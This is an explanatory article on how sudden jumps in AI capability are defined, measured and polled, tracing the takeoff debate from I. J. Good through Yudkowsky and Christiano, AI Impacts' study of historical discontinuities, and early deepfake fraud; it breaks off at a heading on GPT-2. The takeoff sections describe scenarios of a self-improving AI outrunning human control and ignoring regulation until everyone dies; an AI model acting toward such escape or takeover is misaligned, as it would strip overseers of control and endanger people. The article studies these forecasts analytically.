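# Public and expert perceptions of sudden capability jumps in AI systems

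## What counts as a sudden jump, and how concern is measured

Since the late 2010s, both the public and specialists have repeatedly come to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) systems had become much more capable almost overnight. The range of harms people fear from AI has also grown. Early discussion focused mainly on fraud and faked media, but by 2026 pollsters also asked about mass-casualty misuse, loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. Fears and perceived jumps are often linked, because a frightening demonstration can feel like a leap whether or not measured performance changed unusually. People outside the field can also miss a real jump in the measurements.

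People who say that an AI system suddenly became much more capable are claiming a capability jump. Determining whether one occurred requires a method for comparing the new system with the record of earlier ones.

### From test scores to a trend line

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a computer program. Researchers estimate it by giving the system tasks and counting how many it completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score many models, much like a school exam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged": in early 2026 they could reach gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, yet a pop-up advertisement could still derail an entire task. It adds that many models may have trained on the test questions, which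 raises their scores without improving their abilities.

Once the best models score near a benchmark's maximum, the test can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, and scores level off even if the models keep improving. This is called saturation. To address it, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate a single score for each model from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's charts also show how a benchmark can create the appearance of a leap. The expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as general ability rises, and if the curve is steep, an ordinary improvement in ability can take a model from mostly failing the test to mostly passing it.

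To draw a trend line, researchers plot results by date and fit a line through them, which gives an expected result for the next date. The trend depends on which models they include. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones, so a plot of everything would confuse progress in what AI can do with changes in what companies sell. Researchers therefore mostly plot frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at their date. Another reason is that evaluators tend to test frontier models first, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so the data on weaker models are patchy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for the frontier, so the boundary moves as the technology does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stricter by default and includes a model only if it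 beat every earlier release.

A plot of only record-breaking models partly reflects when companies choose to release them, so a burst of frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying progress hasn't sped up. To guard against this, Epoch AI also ran its analysis on a version of the data in which the score climbs in a straight line from one record to the next, and its main conclusions held.

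Whether growth looks sudden also depends on the vertical axis. Something that doubles every year shoots upward on an ordinary axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. One widely cited measure, the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR, grows roughly exponentially. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The same time-horizon results can fairly be described as an explosion or as a continuation of the trend.

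### Four things people call a jump

Take an invented benchmark with no upper limit, and the best score on it each year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 48 |

Suppose a score rises by 4 points a year for five years, and continuing that trend would put year 6 at 40. If the new model scores 48, it is 8 points above the trend.

The result of 48 in year 6 may be a discontinuity, a one-off rise to a level far above what the past trend predicted. The old trend would have reached 48 only in year 8, so the result came two years early. Whether two years is "far" is a matter of convention. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes a search for such breaks in the history of technology, sets the threshold at ten years. If the result is a discontinuity, progress now returns to its old pace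 from a higher level, reaching 52 in year 7 and 56 in year 8.

The change may instead be an acceleration, a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In that case, the score reaches 60 in year 7 and 72 in year 8. The new rate is 12 points a year, compared with 4 before, so the slope ratio is 3. This ratio depends on where the analyst puts the break. If the recent period starts at year 4 instead of year 5, the score rises 16 points in the two years to year 6, and the slope ratio drops to 2.

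In year 6 nobody can tell a one-off step from an acceleration, because the data point that would separate them does not exist yet. By year 10 the step leads to a score of 64 and the acceleration to 96. The researchers at AI Impacts generally kept the old trend after one result far above the line, and switched to a faster one only after two in a row. That rule seems about right, and it means that anyone who announces an acceleration in the week of a model's release is usually claiming more than one point can support. The same confusion is common in arguments about AI's future, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. The two can also occur together, as a step up followed by a steeper line.

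The invented series is also much tidier than real ones. When data are scattered, a point above the line may just be noise, which is why AI Impacts reserved "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, well within the margin of uncertainty, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

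For a translation agency that can hand over its routine work only to a system scoring at least 38, AI was useless for five years and could do the job in year 6. This is a dramatic change for the agency, and it would have been just as dramatic if the new model had scored 40, exactly on trend. A threshold crossing is steady progress that passes a point where practical consequences change abruptly. The agency cannot tell from its own experience whether it saw only a threshold crossing or whether the underlying score jumped as well.

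The standard physical example of a critical threshold is a nuclear chain reaction, which If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* applies to AI. If each neutron produces slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. If a little more uranium raises that number to slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) gives the example of boats that improve steadily until they can reach the next island. It argues that such thresholds should seldom produce leaps in value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would know this and would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers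 would pay accordingly, so value for money would hardly change even though bullet speed had jumped.

AI Impacts admits that this is a theoretical argument with uncertain support. The argument also assumes that people know roughly where the threshold lies, which If Anyone Builds It denies in the case of AI. It has some force for a threshold that everyone can see, such as passing a professional exam, but little for one that nobody has located, since no one can direct investment at it.

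Some tests build a threshold into the scoring. *How good is Mythos?* discusses a simulated cyberattack on which the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten attempts each. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded three times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice. All older models scored zero, so their scores can't be used to fit a useful trend. Measured by the average number of steps completed, Mythos Preview looks slightly ahead of trend, though on only a handful of data points.

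The remaining meaning is surprise, or progress that exceeded someone's expectations, whether or not it departed from the trend. A forecaster who thought the field was stalling and predicted 37 for year 6 would be surprised by 40. Another, who had heard about a much larger model in training and predicted 50, would find 48 mildly disappointing. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the result shocked much of the world, but If Anyone Builds It notes that researchers can plot in hindsight how AI methods had been improving all along. Such a curve is good evidence against a discontinuity, but weak evidence that people should have seen the result coming.

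### Asking people what worries them

Concern is no easier to observe than capability. Pollsters measure it by asking questions, and the type of question partly determines whether a new fear appears to replace an old one or add to it.

The simplest way to measure concern is to name one risk and ask people how concerned they are about it. In October 2025, for *Study Report*, Travis M. had 403 people in the United States rate 16 AI risks, one at a time and in random order, on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Such ratings show how strong each worry is, but they also let people report high concern about every risk. People who were more concerned about one risk tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two risks, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation. So a higher rating for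 AI scams might reflect a new fear of scams or just more unease about AI in general. The exact order of the risks also means little, because many neighbouring risks in the ranking had overlapping confidence intervals (the ranges that plausibly contain the true averages).

Asking people to pick their top three worries from a list forces them to set priorities, so it can show which of the listed worries come first. It is close to useless for showing whether new fears have replaced old ones or added to them, because the number of picks is fixed. If everyone uses all three picks, the percentages always add up to 300. If 30% of people then choose a newly added option, such as human extinction, the older options must lose 30 percentage points between them, even if nobody has become less afraid of deepfakes.

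Listing possible answers in a poll prompts people to choose them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it. When people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. Open-ended questions are closer to what is on people's minds, but Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) notes that many people skip them and that the quality of the answers varies widely. A poll that lists "loss of control over AI" as an option can show that people will endorse the worry, but not that they had it before they were asked.

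A forced choice between two risks shows which one more people put first, but not how much they care about either. A 60–40 split could occur whether the public is terrified or bored. The result also depends heavily on how the options are labelled. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half its sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, the second option was "the war on terrorism", which won by 52% to 33%. Labels would probably have a similar effect on a choice between "deepfakes" and either "advanced AI" or "an AI-designed pandemic", though the size of the effect is unknown.

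To show change with any of these questions, a pollster has to ask it more than once. For the results to be comparable, Pew Research Center calls for identical wording, a similar place in the questionnaire, and attention to any switch between telephone and online interviews. Question order alone can change the answers. In December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just been asked about Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. A pollster who moved that question between two surveys could have reported a ten-point change in opinion that never happened. So a 2019 poll on deepfakes and a 2026 poll on extinction cannot show that concern moved from one to the other.

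Even a properly repeated question has limits. Surveying new respondents each round shows the net change in the population, but only surveying the same people again can show who changed their minds. A question that must last for years also has to be vague. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on the AIMS survey of US opinion, whose designers wanted its main questions to make sense to laypeople for years or decades, and so avoided naming AI systems, companies or examples common at the time. Such questions help track long-run attitudes but are not much use for tracking fear of cloned voices. Even when the wording stays the same, "artificial intelligence" may well have brought different things to mind before and after people had used a chatbot.

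It is hard to know in advance which changes of wording will affect the concern people report. When Travis M. gave half the participants a longer description of each risk with examples, average concern rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Yet 55% of the same participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. Asking people whether they agree or disagree with a statement can also bias the results, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they hear.

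Poll results also vary by chance. For a simple random sample of n people and a percentage near 50, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 3 points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 400. The margin for the difference between two polls of 1,000 is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. These margins cover only random sampling error. No published margin of error includes the effects of prompting, labelling and question order, which ranged from 10 to 23 points in Pew's experiments.

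Two questions remain about the period from the late 2010s to 2026. Did concern shift from fraud and faked media to large-scale harm, or did people add new fears to the ones they already had? And when people said that AI capability had jumped, were they right, and if so, in which of the four senses had it jumped?

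## Predictions of a sudden leap and the search for precedents, 1965 to 2021

The argument that machine intelligence will one day leap ahead predates any data that could test it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

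Good's argument leaves open how fast machines would improve. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would meet his premises, but the result would not be an explosion. Much of the later dispute has been about how fast self-improvement would be and how useful AI would already be before it began.

### How fast the loop would run

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson that an AI could improve itself very quickly. People have improved their tools and methods of reasoning, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI could inspect its own program, change it and test the changes on copies, so each gain would help it find the next. Yudkowsky expected this to happen inside a single project, which would overtake the rest of the world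 before anyone could catch up. The scenario became known as "foom". In the typical version, according to the later essay *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power.

Yudkowsky also compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a uranium pile produces an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its original level over 10,000 generations. Raising that average to 1.001 makes the number grow about 22,000 times instead, though an engineer would see almost no difference between the two designs.

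The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the optimisation power O applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its recalcitrance R (how hard it is to improve):

dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers do nearly all the work, the effort put into improving the system (O) hardly depends on its intelligence (I), so intelligence grows linearly if resistance to improvement (R) is also steady. Eventually the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and O starts to rise with I. Suppose O = cI, where c is a constant. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If R falls as the system gets smarter, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = (c/k)I², and I follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.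 If R instead rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth stays linear.

The speed of a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which nobody had measured. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. Even his hyperbola is an acceleration with no discontinuity. AI Impacts makes this point about the intelligence explosion in general, because each step is only slightly faster than the last, though the result could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

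### The gradual view

Hanson thought AI might bring another change in growth rates like those from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, after which the world economy could double in weeks or months. He doubted that one project could do this alone or get far ahead of the others. Firms and countries buy, copy and steal one another's innovations, so advances made in one place tend to spread. He also expected AI systems to become capable by accumulating a great deal of specific knowledge, most of which a small team would have to get from others.

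By 2018 the best-known defender of the gradual view was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, whose essay "Takeoff speeds" revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world nearly as much. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have found it worthwhile to raise half that sum and train an AI that merely transformed it, because doing so would bring six months of enormous profits. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano nonetheless gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

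Christiano also defined the disagreement in terms of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. If output went from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the fifth, takeoff would be slow. If output rose from 100 to 113 over four years and then jumped to 226 in the fifth, takeoff would be fast.

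The word "slow" has misled people ever since. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems arrive, so it can mean larger effects sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers predictably take the word to mean that advanced AI is further off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth change can still be very quick. Instead of output doublings, the economic model discussed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, which it estimates at about three years.

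History offers a little evidence on whether growth can skip the slower doubling that Christiano's definition requires. Kokotajlo, checking the record for AI Impacts, found one probable case at the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when output seems to have doubled without a doubling over the preceding 24,000 years. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled over the 1,200 years before that, but this case narrowly fails because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year window. Estimates of prehistoric output are so rough that neither case is strong evidence.

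### What each side would accept as evidence

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several hours on a chat server trying to find a prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky had first gone through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. He agreed that every powerful technology has precursors but denied that they have proportionate effects. In his view, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights would not necessarily do 95% of what the finished one does. He asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

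Yudkowsky's main example was that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will push for usefulness at every stage, and a quantity that people are directly trying to raise tends to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the leap matters less than the fact that it happened. He argued that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an animal that could learn almost anything, so designs with that property can be found. I think both points hold. The human case shows that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in generality, but it doesn't show that AI developers will reach that change before weaker systems become valuable.

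They also disagreed about the record of AI itself. Yudkowsky counted the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 as surprises for anyone who had followed Hanson. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend in Go. Before AlphaGo, individual programmers had set the standard. He said a large, well-funded laboratory can jump a few years ahead when it enters such a field, but that this becomes much harder once an industry has invested trillions of dollars. He proposed to check by plotting Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess and Go players, against time or research spending. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could draw such a graph for AI as a whole, because he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis.

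Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, as a nearer-term test. Christiano expected its value to start below about $10 million a year and double roughly every year. He would have been surprised if a product suddenly earned far more than its research had cost. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth curve, but they couldn't agree on terms. Yudkowsky also considered revenue a poor measure, because competition can keep a company's earnings low while its product creates great value.

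World output is an even worse test between them. Christiano expected AI to raise it dramatically before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep it near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore both, at which point everyone would die. A decade of ordinary growth would therefore fit Yudkowsky's view, and would count against Christiano's only if overwhelmingly powerful AI then appeared. When they considered betting on a year of 10% growth, Christiano said that Yudkowsky would not get to win until doom.

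Christiano thought Yudkowsky should lose some credit for this asymmetry. His complaint was that someone who says the other side keeps being surprised by events should have predicted those events beforehand. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the theory false. Yudkowsky's confident claims were about AI far beyond anything that existed in 2021, and a theory can be right about such AI but useless for predicting next year's products.

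They did treat individual results as evidence. When they continued their discussion that autumn, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, would flatly contradict Christiano's view of modern AI. Two weeks earlier he had credited Christiano with "an iota of evidence" from another result. In November they exchanged odds on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests by then. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would have the technical ability at over 16%.

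In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, without solving that year's sixth and hardest problem. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's, which is one bit of evidence in his favour. This is mainly evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics, because steady progress at a higher rate than Christiano assumed would have produced the same result as a sudden leap.

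### Measuring how many years early

Even if nobody could say how AI would behave, researchers at AI Impacts could study how often other technologies had advanced in sudden leaps. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they substantially updated in April 2020, they collected likely examples, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own reading and from outside suggestions. They then chose a measure for each example, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and gathered historical figures.

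At every point in a series they extended the earlier trend and asked when it would have reached the new value. For a straight-line trend the calculation is:

years early = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years since the last value

In their example, a metric stands at 600, has been gaining 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would take 100 years at the earlier rate, so the metric reaches its new value 95 years early. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100.

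The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the curve. Take a metric that stands at 100 and has lately been gaining about 2 a year, and suppose that it reaches 160 one year later. On a straight line it needed 30 years, so it is 29 years early. If the metric had really been growing by 2% a year, the old trend needed ln(1.6)/ln(1.02), or about 24 years, and the result is about 23 years early. Or the trend may be a hyperbola such as 100/(1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years from now. That curve also starts out gaining 2 a year, but it gets to 160 in under 19 years and to infinity in 50. With a jump to 1,000, the choice of curve matters far more:

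| Value after one year | Early on a straight line | Early on 2% yearly growth | Early on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 29 years | 23 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 | 449 years | 115 years | 44 years |

The jump to 1,000 is large on the first two curves and moderate on the third, the hyperbola. No jump from this starting point could be large on the hyperbola, because that curve reaches infinity within 50 years. The three curves would be hard to tell apart over a short history, so the analyst's choice of curve can determine in advance whether a jump counts as large.

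AI Impacts' "robust" label gave some protection against short or noisy histories, because a trend with such a history needed a bigger jump to qualify. The label is a personal judgement. Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. They judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 to be both robust and large.

One event can cause a jump in several trends, and ten events accounted for those 14. Grace (2020) lists them in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. The paper gives the number of trends examined as 37 in its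 introduction and 38 in its summary.

### What the large jumps looked like

Nuclear weapons are the precedent closest to the popular idea of a sudden leap. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. However, AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, because the first bombs were so expensive that they may have delivered no more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives.

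The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, came about 350 years early on one of the study's measures of crossing speed, without any sudden improvement in aircraft. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but those gains did not count towards the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had been able to make the crossing at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Crossing a threshold in range therefore produced a discontinuity in speed. Something similar happened with missiles, since a ballistic missile can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling very fast. Grace suggests that a person who had watched rocket speeds catching up with aircraft speeds could have predicted that jump.

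The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, it came around 400 years early. But a hyperbola heading to infinity in the late 1860s fitted the warships better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It is odd that the case still counts as robust when the result depends so heavily on the choice of curve. The hyperbola is no more reliable for prediction, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance gives the same kind of curve, and ships are one example of such a curve failing to continue.

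Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic, which came 140 years earlier than the trend predicted. After that jump, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast. Of the 15 trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, 14 did so at a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a confirmed leap is a reason to expect further fast progress, and the common assumption that a surprising result is a one-off would often be wrong.

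The two AI trends in the study were much steadier. Chess programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 never jumped ten years ahead of the trend, and a value about four years ahead stands out on the chart because the ratings around it rise so smoothly. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of data.

### Whether other technologies are a fair guide to AI

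Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust discontinuity. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance for an arbitrary technology, because they went looking for trends that people had described as discontinuous. They also followed some trends for only part of their history, which would make the figure too low. Large robust discontinuities occurred about once in a thousand years per trend and accounted for about 14% of total progress. Both figures are averages over very different trends, and neither converts directly into a probability for AI.

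The results depended heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the ten events came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else, according to AI Impacts. This gives Christiano some support, because few people try to maximise a ship's size for its own sake. The three trends closest to overall value, after costs, had no discontinuities. But three is a small number, and Grace notes that these trends were particularly hard to measure, so the study may have missed some.

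Sparse records can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead of their trend, compared with 10 to 25 years for Whitney's famous machine of 1793. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the machines in between have been lost. Grace expected many details to change with more work, but she would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

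Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also more of a problem for AI than for ships or pyramids, because the same number of years requires a much larger jump in a fast-moving field. A sudden rise of 22% is ten years early in a field that grows by 2% a year, but a result has to be about a thousand times better than the last one if the main metric doubles every year. A very fast-moving technology could shock everyone repeatedly without ever producing a moderate discontinuity. The study's finding that chess and image recognition had none is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and a jump of two or three years in AI may deserve as much attention as a jump of a century in bridge building.

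AI Impacts also reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI. Its researchers found none of them convincing but left the question open. They responded to the intelligence explosion argument by noting that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. They wanted a specific reason to think this one exceptional, or a quantitative model showing rapid growth. Another argument was that developers could copy the first AGI onto millions of computers overnight. The researchers replied that the copies would mostly displace slightly worse AI already running on those machines. Copying would therefore cause a sudden jump only if the first AGI were already much better than the AI it replaced.

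Their reply to the idea that intelligence rests on one simple discovery is less satisfying. They argued that society has invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. At the time they had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. The completed study found 63 events that caused such a jump, and Grace wrote in 2020 that discontinuities, including large ones, were more common than she had previously thought. The higher count somewhat weakens the argument from rarity but does not affect their reply about copying.

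Yudkowsky objected that people who argue this way treat smooth progress as the default and demand a justification for every exception. He asked why steady manufacturing industries were a better comparison for AGI than the first working nuclear pile or the first humans. AI Impacts looked for exceptions and counted nuclear weapons among them, which partly addresses his objection, but its study doesn't show whether AI is also an exception. The atomic bomb could be anticipated from the physics of fission but not from a thousand years of data on explosives. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his pattern. He said that arguments for a fast takeoff would have largely persuaded him if they were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting the nuclear jump, but he had not yet found any that were.

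## Fraud and synthetic media as the leading fear, 2017 to 2022

The debate about a sudden leap concerned machines that nobody had built. From 2017 onwards, the news reported much smaller AI harms that had real victims. Late in 2017, a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He used freely available machine-learning software and ordinary footage of the actresses. Other users soon turned the method into an app that needed little technical skill, and Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. "Deepfake" became the general word for synthetic media (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) that imitate a real person. The first victims suffered sexual humiliation and lost control of their own image, but they didn't lose money.

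The best-known early case of financial loss came in March 2019, when the head of a British energy company took a phone call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He thought he recognised his boss's slight German accent, and he sent the money. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the fraudsters had used AI software to imitate the voice. The public evidence for this is mainly the insurer's account, and a skilled human mimic might have been able to imitate the voice as well.

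### What specialists expected criminals to do

A year before that phone call, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had warned that criminals would use speech synthesis for impersonation. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and campaign groups, and the paper grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only technologies that existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years.

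"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Its clearest example of the first effect was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal message to trick a particular victim. To illustrate with invented numbers, a fraudster who writes 40 such messages a week and succeeds with one in ten gets four victims. A mass mailing of 100,000 generic messages that fools one person in 50,000 gets two. This trade-off between reach and success limits phishing. Software that could write 100,000 personal messages as well as the fraudster does would remove the trade-off and produce 10,000 victims.

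Brundage and colleagues applied the same reasoning to physical attacks, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that no team of human pilots could steer. They also applied it to politics, where they worried about mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. They thought the political dangers were greatest in authoritarian states.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) based part of its case on what it called "sudden performance gains" on many commonly studied tasks. In about five years, the best image-recognition systems had gone from labelling around 70% of pictures correctly to 98%, against a human score of 95%. Over a similar period, computer-generated faces had gone from crude to nearly indistinguishable from photographs. But the paper also warned that researchers often choose to study a task because it is tractable, so rapid progress on popular tasks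 is weaker evidence about AI as a whole than it seems. It noted that nobody had tracked performance comprehensively across fields. In 2018 there was therefore no general trend line to show whether the gains were sudden.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) leaves out accidents, mass unemployment, races between developers who neglect safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast for people to intervene. It calls the last three "real, important, and urgent". It also puts human-level AI outside its main scope, although it mentions that most AI researchers in one survey thought it more likely than not within fifty years. The report's focus on fraud, drones and propaganda reflects a scope chosen in advance, so it is not a full record of what experts feared in 2018.

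In February 2019 University College London brought together 31 people for two days to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from government, defence and the police, and seven from private companies. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four criteria:

- harm to victims or society
- profit to the criminal, including non-financial aims such as terror
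- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
- difficulty of defeat, or how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

Each group placed the crimes on a grid with a few spaces at each end and more in the middle, which forced its members to decide which ones really stood out. The organisers turned the positions into scores from −3 to 3, averaged them across groups and standardised them so that the four criteria were comparable. They then combined the scores:

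severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. Severity is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for harm and 1.0 for profit, but −1.0 for achievability and 0.2 for difficulty of defeat. Harm and profit add up to 2.5 and the other two scores to −0.8, so its severity is −0.8, which is below average. This is a sensible rule for police deciding what to prepare for, but it ranks unlikely catastrophes low however terrible they would be. An attack designed to crash the financial markets ended up in the middle group because the participants rated its harm and profit high but doubted that criminals could manage it.

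University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported that audio and video impersonation ranked first among eighteen crimes. It scored high on all four criteria. Participants imagined fraudsters posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents. They also thought that if even a small share of recordings proved to be convincing fakes, people could more easily dismiss genuine ones. The other five crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems such as power grids, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

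Two of the six crimes could kill many people, so the ranking wasn't only about deception, though deepfakes headed it. The panel was small, with 31 people, most of them from Britain, and the organisers said they had too little data to analyse disagreement between the groups in detail. The organisers also chose most of the crimes themselves. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what informed people in crime prevention considered urgent in 2019, but it doesn't measure how much they worried about AI harms that involve no criminal.

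### The release of GPT-2

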